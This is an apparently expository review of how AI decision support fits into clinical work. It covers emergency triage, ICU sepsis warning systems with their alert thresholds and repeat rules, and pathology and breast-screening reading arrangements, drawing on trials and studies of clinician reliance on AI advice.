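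Some evidence suggests that triage support can work. JikGuard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* describes a study in which critically ill patients moved to critical care more than two hours sooner with decision support. That result is far better than SHAKED's or MARS-ED's, plausibly because software has more effect on a decision that staff have not yet made. But JikGuard's account is second-hand, and waiting times can also fall because of changes in staffing or the number of arrivals.

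### Resuscitation

During resuscitation, the team leader stands at the foot of the bed listening to reports and cannot type a question or read a paragraph. The trauma participants valued a display that tracked what people had said aloud, and the physicians who helped design it asked for abnormal values, changes over time and very little else. The display should also list what nobody has examined or measured yet. One participant warned that a summary can draw attention away from missing information, and a tidy screen may make an incomplete assessment look finished.

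The hardest choice is when to make a recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that an early recommendation is more likely to influence the team but is based on less information, while a later one may be more accurate but come too late to matter. One way to ease this conflict is to limit early recommendations to steps the team can easily undo. After the ambulance report, the system might suggest having blood ready or warning the neurosurgeon, since the team can easily call off these preparations if the child needs neither. It should recommend giving the blood or operating only after the relevant findings are in. Nobody has tested this approach, and preparing for a transfusion may make a team more likely to give one.

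Each recommendation should name one treatment and give the two or three findings behind it, so that the leader can compare them with what she sees in the child. Making her type a reason for disagreeing would take her attention from the patient, so the hospital can ask for it afterwards and use it to judge the system. The hospital should also decide in advance who is responsible when a leader overrides the display, and tell the whole team, because several of the trauma participants expected trouble if they overrode it.

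### Disposition

By the time doctors decide whether to admit, transfer or discharge a patient, they have more results and usually more time, and a single prompt about an order can work well. They also have a working diagnosis that several people may have repeated for hours. The most serious mistake is often sending home a patient who is in danger, because the staff may never see what happens next.

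One kind of software a hospital might want in emergency care forecasts how many patients will need a bed, for use by the staff who manage beds. Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* describes a study, with more than 500 nurses, of a model meant to give care teams time to plan. DHInsights reports that adding the nurses' own predictions to the model's brought no benefit, so there seems to be little reason to make nurses enter a forecast for every patient. However, *Emergency AI Faces Workflow Barriers* describes a hospitalisation forecast that was accurate but had limited adoption and operational impact. A forecast helps only if someone can act on it, for example by freeing a bed or calling in a porter.

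The other kind checks whether a patient is safe to go home, and it should appear when the doctor enters the discharge order. A score such as the one in MARS-ED might be more useful here than it was in the trial. If it appeared only when the doctor was about to discharge a patient with unexpectedly high risk, it would rarely interrupt and could prompt a specific action, such as repeating vital signs or consulting a senior colleague. This is a guess based on the trial's failure, and it would need its own trial.

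Where a simple bedside score already exists, it may be the better choice. Doctors can work out some of these scores in their heads. They can also see when a patient falls outside a score's assumptions, as Saleem and colleagues observe, but they cannot do that with a model that combines hundreds of variables.

Some of the most useful checks need no prediction. For the man with the pain in his side, the prompt could show that he is 71, that this would be his first kidney stone and that his record has no image of his aorta. A bedside ultrasound takes only a few minutes, and if his aorta looks abnormal, the doctor can call a surgeon while the patient is still in the building.

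## Intensive care: continuous data and repeated warnings

Suppose the man with the pain in his side reaches the operating theatre in time and surgeons repair his aorta. He then spends several days in intensive care, where monitors track his heart rate and blood pressure continuously and nurses send blood to the laboratory several times a day. Unlike the emergency staff, who had too little information about him, the intensive care staff have more than anyone can read. Software can use this information to recalculate his risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day.

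When a patient is scored this often, even a low error rate produces frequent false alarms. If a patient were scored every 15 minutes and each score had an independent 1% chance of setting off a false alarm, the patient would have a 62% chance of at least one false alarm every day. The true figure would be lower because consecutive scores use mostly the same measurements, but this overlap also means that one odd reading can set off several alarms in a row.

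Treatment also changes the data. A vasopressor, a drug that narrows the blood vessels, can keep a patient's blood pressure normal while an infection gets worse, so a model that ignores the drug may underestimate the patient's risk. A sedative can lower blood pressure in a patient who has no infection, and a model that ignores it may overestimate the risk.

Experienced specialists who agree that a patient has sepsis may still disagree about how much fluid to give. The patient's recovery or death won't settle the disagreement, because nobody can see how the patient would have done with a different amount.

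### From measurement to response

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes COMPOSER-LLM, a sepsis warning system. It runs in two emergency departments in San Diego, but a warning in intensive care would go through much the same steps.

Every hour, the system collects each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, medications, existing illnesses and clinical notes. An older model, COMPOSER, calculates a risk score from everything except the notes. The system sends an alert if the score is above 0.75 and takes no further action if it is below 0.5. For scores in between, an LLM searches the notes for signs of sepsis and of illnesses that resemble it, and a separate calculator ranks the possible diagnoses. The system then sends an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five diagnoses and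 the LLM finds a suspicion of bacterial infection.

COMPOSER alone used a single alert threshold of 0.6. For scores in the middle band, the combined system also uses the notes, so it can cancel an alert at a score of 0.65 or add one at 0.55. In 1,746 emergency visits, the combined system caught 72% of sepsis cases, compared with 73% for COMPOSER alone, and false alarms fell from 0.037 to 0.0087 per patient-hour. In a 20-bed unit, that would mean about two false alarms per 12-hour shift instead of nine.

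The alert appears in the nurse's view of the patient's record. The nurse can repeat the measurements and call a doctor, who may order blood cultures and antibiotics. When software rescores patients this often, the hospital also needs a repeat rule, which sets how soon the same patient can set off another alert.

### How threshold and repeat rule set the number of alerts

In a hypothetical 20-bed unit, a model scores every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, which produces 960 scores in a 12-hour night shift. Four patients score above 30, for 12 hours, 6 hours, 2 hours and 1 hour. Only the first two score above 50, for 6 hours and 1 hour. Each of these periods is continuous.

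| Repeat rule | Alerts with a threshold of 30 | Alerts with a threshold of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Every score above the threshold sets off an alert | 84 | 28 |
| Two hours of silence for that patient after each alert | 11 | 4 |
| Eight hours of silence for that patient after each alert | 5 | 2 |

The repeat rule matters more here than the threshold. Raising the threshold also stops all alerts for two patients, one of whom may have sepsis. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes a similar trade-off. The researchers chose a threshold to limit alert fatigue, and the model caught 76% of cases instead of the 80% they had aimed for.

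Silencing repeat alerts keeps all four patients in view but can delay a warning about a new problem. Suppose pain raises the man's score at 10 p.m. and the nurse rightly dismisses the alert. If an infection raises it again at 1 a.m., an eight-hour silence will delay the next alert until 6 a.m.

In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found signs of this problem in version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with a widely used electronic record system. They tested it on 31,951 hospital stays without showing staff the scores. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Silencing the model for eight hours after each alert lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues suspect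 that early false alarms silenced later, useful ones. The test may be too harsh, since an earlier alert could already have made staff more watchful. Even so, a safer repeat rule would end the silence if the score rose well above the level that triggered the first alert.

The same study shows how much a model's measured performance depends on what researchers count. When they counted each hospital stay once, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they assessed the predictions hour by hour, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the false alerts rose to 24 for every true one. The per-stay method uses a patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis and ignores any earlier false alarms. It may suit a hospital that wants to put patients on a watch list, but the hourly count is closer to what a nurse experiences.

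### Predicting what the team already suspects

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient may have an infection and orders blood cultures and a lactate test, which can show that tissues are short of oxygen. The lactate result raises the model's sepsis risk score, and an alert appears. If the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis two hours later, the alert counts as an early prediction, although it gave the doctor no new information.

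Researchers usually identify sepsis cases with the Sepsis-3 standard, which counts a patient only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, and the patient's organs were failing. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed does not count as a case, so missing that patient does not lower a model's measured accuracy.

*Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* gives separate results for patients whom staff already suspected of having sepsis. The model caught 97.5% of cases in which staff had started screening for sepsis within 30 minutes of triage, but only 76% of the others. An overall figure of 85% would not show that the model performed worse on the cases where help was most needed.

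Newer models can detect sepsis before clinicians begin to test for or treat it. In Wong, Currey and colleagues' *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), the AUC of version 2 of the Epic model fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. Among the cases it caught, its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across four health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* also reports that excluding predictions made after orders for cultures and antibiotics did not reduce the AUC under Sepsis-3, but excluding those made after the first lactate order reduced it to 0.75.

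### Sepsis warnings in use

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had tested it thoroughly. One validation, cited in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, found that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The pause came a few weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 admission, when even accurate alerts could have overwhelmed the staff.

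The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) has a better record. Researchers followed its use with 590,736 patients in five hospitals. Among patients with sepsis, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours than when they did not. But TREWS monitored all of these patients, so the study compared prompt and late responses to its alerts, not care with and without the system. Staff may respond late when the unit is overloaded or the illness is hard to diagnose, and either could raise mortality by itself.

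Bayesian Health (2026) announced in May that the FDA had cleared its TREWS system, the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive clearance. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* explains that this kind of clearance means the agency considers the device substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The clearance does not establish that TREWS saves lives.

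Wong and colleagues ran the largest recent test of a sepsis model, which covered 227,091 hospital encounters. Each health system had adjusted version 2 of the Epic model to its own patients. The researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of cases, and the table shows the results.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Threshold score | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts for each case within 12 hours |
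|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 20% | 21 |

Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site, but Michigan would miss many more cases if it used Emory's threshold. The model did worse at the two systems that consisted only of large referral hospitals, where more infections began after admission. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts improved survival. They also did not analyse intensive care patients separately, and cases in that group may be even harder to predict.

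*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only 3 of 11 studies of sepsis alerts had examined real-world clinical effects. The best evidence that alerts can speed up treatment comes from two randomised trials in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, though both involved emergency patients. In one, at a Thai hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. In the other, an alert in the record combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients also spent more days alive and out of hospital. The trial tested the alert and the message together, so how much the pharmacist contributed is unknown.

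### Adding a language model to COMPOSER

*Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, compares COMPOSER with COMPOSER-LLM in two emergency departments. Clinicians answered "no infection suspected" to 25% to 30% of alerts before the switch to COMPOSER-LLM and 18% to 22% afterwards, a significantly lower rate than the earlier trend predicted. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but the difference was not significant, so the study does not show that the switch sped up or delayed antibiotics.

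The lower rate of dismissal is plausible. In a six-week test by Shashikumar and colleagues, about 42% of the combined system's alerts were false. But when two clinicians reviewed 50 false alarms, they agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. These figures suggest that about 16% of alerts would be for patients with no suspected infection, which is close to the rate of dismissal in the later study.

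The rise in alerts is harder to explain. The abstract reports 2,539 alerts in the 20 months before the change and 1,978 in the eight months after it, so the monthly average nearly doubled, from about 127 to 247. Clinicians dismissed a smaller share of alerts but probably a larger number, which does not fit the steep fall in false alarms in the earlier test. Departments may have been busier, or the hospital may have changed how it recorded alerts. A before-and-after study cannot rule out these explanations, so a hospital should track the number of alerts per shift as well as the share that staff accept.

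### Why treatment advice is harder than a warning

Treatment recommendations are harder to check than warnings. A warning can be compared, at least roughly, with what later happens to the patient, but a recommendation implies that one plan is better than another, and each patient receives only one of them. Developers have trained models to recommend fluids and vasopressors from the records of past patients. In such records, the sickest patients often receive the most treatment and are still the most likely to die, so a model can wrongly learn that treatment is harmful. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that critics found early models recommending nonsensical actions and undertreating patients with severe sepsis, and that no hospital has adopted these treatment models in practice.

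In an earlier experiment, some clinicians followed one part of such a recommendation and changed another, rather than accepting or rejecting it as a whole. Simply counting how often clinicians agree with the advice is therefore a poor measure of its effect.

### Eight reasoning cues

Sivaraman and colleagues therefore studied reasoning cues, single pieces of information that might influence how a doctor thinks about a case. They first observed six intensive care teams on their morning rounds. Then 25 fellows, qualified doctors in specialist training, thought aloud as they planned treatment for four complex sepsis patients from a research database. Each fellow had AI information for three of the four patients. The software used data from similar past patients to produce eight kinds of cue, which the researchers combined in seven screens.

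| Cue | Effect on the fellows' reasoning |
|---|---|
| Features that fit similar patients | None observed |
| Unusual features of the case | Made them re-examine conflicting signs |
| Risk score | A moderate score encouraged a small test dose of fluid; a very high or low one confirmed existing plans |
| Difference in risk between plans | Tipped the choice towards one plan, or reassured them that the options were similar |
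| How often other clinicians chose a plan | Rare choices prompted second thoughts; common ones gave reassurance |
| Whether other clinicians agreed on one action | Agreement steered the choice; disagreement left them freer to follow their own practice |
| Mention of a possible plan | Made them consider an option they might have missed |
| Recommended plan | Accepted if it fitted their own view, otherwise adapted or rejected, sometimes with new reasons |

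A list of options can influence doctors' decisions even if it recommends none of them. In one case, 12 of the 19 fellows whose screen mentioned diuretics (drugs that remove fluid through the kidneys) considered giving them, and nine did. Only one of the six fellows without AI considered them.

It was not always clear that the influence improved decisions. Another patient, a woman in her eighties, risked needing a ventilator if she received more fluid. Every fellow who saw that most clinicians had not given similar patients a vasopressor chose fluids, but the doctors who had actually treated her gave a diuretic. These choices don't show which plan was right, and the study did not measure accuracy. It suggests how cues work, but with only five or six decisions for each combination of screen and patient, it is weaker evidence for which cues to use.

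The clinicians distinguished standard decisions from discretionary ones. They start antibiotics and fluids quickly when they suspect sepsis, and they wanted software to confirm or enforce the guideline at that stage. They were more interested in help with later decisions, such as how much more fluid to give or when to withdraw a vasopressor. One described the unit as "an evidence-free zone". For these later decisions, they preferred figures from similar patients to a recommendation alone.

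### What clinicians say they want

Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, found a similar pattern at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. They surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, and interviewed 11. Five interviewees, all doctors or advanced practice providers, discussed a sepsis case. They were sceptical of AI for the first fluids and antibiotics but more open to it for later fluids, vasopressors and steroids. In the survey, however, antibiotic selection was the most popular use of AI. The two results are compatible if clinicians want help with difficult infections but not routine ones.

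In the survey, 75% of respondents said they would trust AI for a stable ward patient, 47% for a deteriorating one and 44% for a critically ill patient in intensive care. Darla and colleagues suggest testing AI first with less ill patients, for whom trust in it is higher. That may be prudent, but the figures are stated preferences, and the survey did not measure how accurate AI was for each group or what clinicians did with its advice.

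The interviewees also compared mock alerts that suggested a different intravenous fluid. Ten of the 11 preferred an opt-in version to an opt-out one, and eight preferred an alert that did not mention AI. Each pair of alerts differed in several ways, so the reasons for these preferences are uncertain. A preference for opt-in advice about fluids is also weak support for making sepsis warnings passive. Leaving out the word "AI" might reduce irritation, but it would also hide information clinicians need to judge the advice.

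### Who should receive what

The bedside nurse should receive the first sepsis warning because the nurse can quickly see whether a sensor has slipped and repeat the measurement. If the repeat measurement confirms the result, the nurse should be able to forward the warning and the values that changed to the doctor covering the unit with one click. A pharmacist could receive the warning at the same time as the doctor and prepare the antibiotics. Sending every warning to the whole team would add interruptions and let each person assume that someone else had responded.

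The system should not interrupt staff about an infection they are already investigating or treating. But many intensive care patients take antibiotics for days, so a prescription should not stop all warnings. The system should still alert the nurse to a sharp new rise in the score, because the patient may have a second infection or the treatment may have failed.

A trend display should be passive and available to everyone, at the bedside and on rounds. It should plot drug doses beneath the measurements, so nobody mistakes a normal blood pressure on a rising dose of vasopressor for recovery. Unusual features are most useful when clinicians reassess a patient. Fellows in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues wanted to form their own impression first, then see such features if the patient failed to improve.

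Treatment support should change as the illness develops. At the start, the doctor and nurse need a short guideline checklist, with no prediction. Later, the fellow or senior doctor who will decide could open a comparison of reasonable plans before rounds. It should show how many similar patients received each plan and how they fared, and warn that sicker patients may have received different treatment. It should leave out plans that would be dangerous for this patient, because even mentioning them can influence the choice.

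The doctor should then record what result would change the plan, and the nurse should see that result beside the trend. If the man receives a small dose of fluid and needs more oxygen an hour later, the nurse will know to stop the fluid and call the doctor, whether or not his sepsis score has changed.

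## Pathology: images that can be examined again

AI advice is easier to check in pathology than in intensive care because the pathologist can go back to the slide, but some kinds of advice take much longer to check than others.

The pathologist examines a thin slice of tissue on a slide, usually stained purple and pink. In a digital laboratory, a scanner turns the slide into an image that lets her zoom in on single cells. She searches it for tumour and, depending on the case, estimates what share of the cells are cancerous or grades how abnormal the tumour looks. If she is unsure, she can order immunohistochemistry, an extra stain that uses antibodies to colour particular cells. In the prostate, the stain marks the basal cells, which surround benign glands but are absent in nearly all cancers, according to *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry*.

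A pathologist can check an area that AI has marked on a slide in seconds, because she only has to look at the cells inside it. Checking that the AI hasn't missed a tumour takes as long as searching the whole slide, since the tumour could be anywhere. If she searches every unmarked area in full, the AI saves her little time; otherwise, she is relying on it not to have missed anything.

### Four arrangements

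| Arrangement | What happens | Error that becomes likelier | Who can still catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent reader | The AI marks the slide, and the pathologist reads it with the marks visible | She overlooks tumour outside the marks | The same pathologist, if she searches the rest; the laboratory, if it stains slides that look clear |
| Second reader | The pathologist records a diagnosis, then sees the AI's output and decides whether to change it | She reads less carefully because the AI will follow, or gives up a right answer | A colleague who reviews disagreements; nobody, if she and the AI make the same mistake |
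| Sorter of the worklist | The AI scores every case, and those with high scores go first or get more readers | A cancer with a low score waits, or gets only a quick look | The pathologist who eventually reads it |
| Filter | The AI scores every case, and those below a threshold get a benign report without human review | A patient with cancer receives a benign report | Nobody at the time, unless the laboratory audits a sample; later, a doctor who sees the illness progress |

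AI used as a second reader cannot shorten the first reading, because the pathologist finishes it before the AI's output appears. The other arrangements can save reading time only if someone examines less tissue or fewer people examine it.

### Wrong numbers and time pressure

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. This percentage matters because genetic tests need enough tumour DNA. Direct DNA sequencing, for example, requires at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist passes a sample with only 15%, the test may miss a mutation and mislead the doctors choosing the treatment.

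The experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, first judged 20 images without AI. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI's estimate beside them, and could display coloured dots on the cells that the AI had identified. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real model that made substantial errors on about half of the images.

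| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Right judgements that experts gave up for wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The experts' average error fell when they used the AI, though practice may have contributed because the round with AI always came second. But when experts followed the AI across the 25% cut-off, they moved from the correct side to the wrong one more often (38 of the 560 estimates with AI, or about 7%) than from the wrong side to the correct one (29 estimates).

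The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right. If the AI had been wrong in a quarter of them, for example, it would have overturned a correct judgement in 27% of the cases where it was wrong. But some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency, since an expert can judge the same image differently two weeks later. Another round without AI would have shown how often that happens.

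The countdown did not change how often wrong advice overturned a right judgement. The errors in those cases were eight points larger on average with the countdown, but with only 19 cases in each group and a wide spread, that could easily be chance. There is firmer evidence that the countdown made experts rely more on the AI in general. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017), which fits the earlier experiments on anchoring under time pressure. In the overturned judgements alone, average reliance was 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*).

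These averages suggest that the experts tended to compromise with the AI. An expert who would have said 20% might settle on 30% after seeing an AI estimate of 40%. Even this seemingly moderate change moves the sample across the cut-off.

### When the AI repeats the pathologist's mistake

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, used the same experiment to study confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. They selected cases in which the expert was wrong both before and after seeing the AI's estimate. When the AI was wrong in the same direction and within 15 points of the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the expert's final estimate, and the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.25. When the two were further apart, the weights were 0.43 for the AI and 0.47 for the expert.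 Experts were also more confident when the AI's estimate was close to theirs (3.87 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.24).

The difference in weights may be exaggerated, because a statistical model cannot easily identify which of two figures the final answer followed when they are close together. On the simpler scale from 0 to 1, reliance was 0.55 in the first group and 0.49 in the second. People can also reasonably feel more confident when an adviser agrees with them, because agreement usually makes an answer more likely to be right.

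When the pathologist and the AI make the same error, a laboratory that sends only their disagreements to a colleague will never review it. The pathologist will also defend the error with more confidence than she would have had without the AI.

The countdown made experts' acceptance of the AI's estimate depend less on how close it was to their own. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry may rely on the AI whether or not it agrees with them.

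### Concurrent reading: the CONFIDENT trials

Two trials at the University Medical Center Utrecht tested AI as a concurrent reader in routine diagnosis, alternating two-week periods with and without it. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) reports the first trial, CONFIDENT-B. It covered 190 samples of sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes that drain a breast tumour. The software outlined suspicious cells in red, orange or yellow, with red for the most suspicious. Whenever a pathologist found no tumour, the laboratory did an extra stain, which revealed any metastases the pathologist had missed. The table shows how many metastases each reader found without the extra stain.

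| Size of metastasis | Pathologist alone | Pathologist with AI | AI's outlines, all samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm or more | 12 of 13 | 4 of 4 | 17 of 17 |
| Micrometastases, under 2 mm | 7 of 14 | 8 of 10 | 23 of 24 |
| Isolated tumour cells, up to 0.2 mm | 0 of 7 | 3 of 11 | 8 of 18 |

The gain with micrometastases matters most because they usually change treatment, whereas isolated tumour cells change it only in patients who had treatment, such as chemotherapy, before surgery. After adjustment for size, pathologists using AI were about a third less likely to need the extra stain to find a metastasis (relative risk 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.88). Without that adjustment, the rate was only slightly lower with AI (40%) than without it (44%).

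The result also applies only to nodes that contained tumour. The group with AI happened to have more nodes without tumour, all of which needed the stain under the trial's rules. Pathologists therefore found no tumour on the routine slides and had to wait for the stain in 85 of 100 samples with AI and 71 of 90 without.

Reading took an average of 3 minutes 41 seconds with AI and 6 minutes 4 seconds without it. But these averages come from only 27 timings, 23 of them from the same pathologist. The pathologists also knew that a stain would follow if they found nothing, and might have searched longer without that check.

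Pathologists missed two micrometastases while using the software. The software had outlined one of them, but in yellow and orange. An average slide had seven yellow outlines and a sample had about nine slides, so a pathologist would have to look at more than 60 yellow outlines per sample to check them all. The other micrometastasis was in burnt tissue, where nobody could have seen it on the routine slide.

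The second trial, CONFIDENT-P, tested software from the company Paige on prostate biopsies from 82 patients. *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI cut the use of extra stains per patient with cancer by 45% (relative risk 0.55, 95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.72). Pathologists were confident or highly confident in 80% of diagnoses with AI and 56% without it.

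However, pathologists in the control group routinely worked with stained slides, while those with AI ordered stains when they needed them or found no cancer. Some of the saving may come from ordering stains on request, which a laboratory can do without AI. Flach's disclosure in the conference abstract *The CONFIDENT-P trial* also lists research funding from Paige to the institution.

CONFIDENT-P found no saving in reading time. The median was 139 seconds per slide with AI and 112 without (p = 0.2). By contrast, *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* cites a 21.9% reduction in slide evaluation time with Paige's software. The evidence that AI improves accuracy is stronger. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* describes a reader study of 610 biopsies in which the sensitivity of 18 pathologists rose from 88.7% to 96.6% with AI. A laboratory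 should probably not buy such software to speed up reading until it has timed its own pathologists.

### Second reading in three English hospitals

The Articulate Pro study tested Paige's software first as a second reader and then as a concurrent reader. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,613 cases at three hospitals, 1,049 of which involved AI. Some of the paper's authors work for Paige.

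In the second-reader phase, pathologists locked their report before they opened the AI's output. A colleague then reviewed most of the important disagreements. This changed 21 of 386 reports (5.4%), and five of the changes could have affected the patient's care. The protocol required a review in 142 cases, nearly seven for every report that changed. The third hospital stopped this phase after 11 cases because the data entry and compulsory reviews took too long.

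Nineteen of the 21 changes were to the Grade Group, a scale from 1 to 5 for how aggressive a prostate cancer looks. The published case list shows that the final grade matched the AI's in only nine of them. In the other ten, the final grade differed from both the AI's and the first pathologist's. In two of those, the first pathologist's grade was 3, the AI's was 4 and the final grade was 2. The AI was often useful because it prompted another human review, even when its own grade was wrong.

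One of the two changed diagnoses shows how having AI as a second reader can alter the pathologist's first reading. The pathologist noticed a tiny suspicious area, thought it was probably benign and considered an extra stain, but recorded a benign result, expecting the AI to flag the area if it needed the stain. The AI flagged it, and the final diagnosis was a low-grade cancer. The study counts this as a correction, but the pathologist might have ordered the stain if no AI had been available.

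When pathologists later used the AI as a concurrent reader, the odds that a case needed extra stains were 50% to 67% lower than before AI. The average time to a report also fell by 30.1 hours at one hospital. Browning and colleagues report no other major changes to the work between the two periods, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out smaller ones.

### Sorting by risk, and why mammography is different

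The best evidence for sorting comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

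An early analysis of 80,033 women, which Sánchez reviews, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives later figures of 6.4 and 5.0, with no significant rise in false positives. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, which implies that about one examination in eight was still read twice. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, were 12% less common with AI, though not significantly so. The trial's aim was to show that AI-supported reading was no worse.

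According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software in MASAI gave radiologists decision support as well as sorting examinations, so some of the extra cancers may be due to concurrent reading. In ScreenTrustCAD, another study the paper describes, two radiologists read without seeing the AI's result. Examinations above a set score then went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected them. This takes more time than MASAI's method, but the AI cannot influence the first two readings.

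A pathology laboratory cannot simply copy MASAI. Many screening programmes use two readers, so removing one still leaves a person to catch the AI's mistakes. A biopsy often has only one reader, and removing that reader would mean no person examines the cases the AI marks as low-risk. Cancer is also rare in screening, so most examinations can go into the low-risk group. At the three English hospitals, 61% to 76% of prostate cases were cancer before they introduced the AI, so far fewer could go into that group.

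A biopsy report also often settles the diagnosis and guides treatment, whereas a suspicious mammogram leads to more tests. Screening programmes monitor their interval cancers, which *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* calls a key quality indicator. A laboratory that stopped reading some slides would need its own way to find out what it had missed.

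There is not yet enough evidence to justify filtering biopsies. *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system* tested Paige's software on stored biopsies from 100 patients, with "benign (no further review needed)" as one of its two categories. The software flagged every patient with cancer and cleared 78% of the others. But with so few patients, its true sensitivity could be as low as 93%. In a laboratory with 1,000 patients, half of them with cancer, a filter like this would save pathologists from reviewing about 390 cases and could miss up to 35 cancers.

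In Articulate Pro's second-reader phase, Paige's software failed to flag 11 cases that pathologists reported as abnormal. Two were cancers and nine were suspicious findings short of cancer. The reference was the pathologist's final report, so the count excludes any cancer that both the pathologist and the AI missed.

Using the score only to order the worklist is safer. A patient with a probable cancer could get a result sooner, and a pathologist would still read every slide. The laboratory should mix some low-scoring cases among the others so that she doesn't read them all at the end of the day, when she is tired and expects to find nothing.

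### Scanners, stains and silent failure

Laboratories prepare tissue differently, and scanners vary in how they reproduce its colours. A pathologist can usually see that a slide is pale or blurred and adjust for it. A model trained on slides that were prepared or scanned differently may make more mistakes, but its output will look just as precise as usual.

Rosbach and colleagues, for example, trained their AI on one collection of breast cancer images and used it on images from three collections. It was highly accurate on about half of these images and made large errors on many of the rest, which they attribute to differences between the collections. One collection contained bowel cancer, so the collections differed in cancer type as well as staining. The experts saw a percentage in the same format for every image, whether or not the AI was accurate.

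A scanner can also leave tissue out. *Value of Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Lymph Node Metastases* describes an automatic system from 2003 that found 19 of 20 micrometastases. The twentieth lay outside the area the instrument could scan. The system also could not analyse slides with too much stain debris, but that failure was much less dangerous because staff could see they had no result.

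Accuracy tests often leave out the slides most likely to cause problems. *AI for pathologists*, a study of the same lymph node software that Utrecht used, excluded slides with artefacts, poor staining or an uncertain diagnosis. Varied test material gives a better idea of how software will perform elsewhere. The PANDA challenge, a competition to grade prostate cancer, used 10,616 slides from different scanners and staining protocols, according to *Artificial intelligence in genitourinary pathology*.

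Before buying the software, a laboratory should test it on its own slides, including bad ones. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues suggest that other laboratories could send a series of slides to Utrecht for this test. The display should outline the tissue the AI analysed, so that staff can easily see if it missed a corner. Staff should also rerun a fixed set of slides with known answers whenever they change the scanner, the stain or the software.

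Even an improvement in the software can change which cases a threshold selects. In a comparison of two versions of a mammography model, the newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%. Under MASAI's rule, that change would have halved the share of those cancers seen by only one reader. Another update could just as easily lower the scores.

### Designs for search, counting and grading

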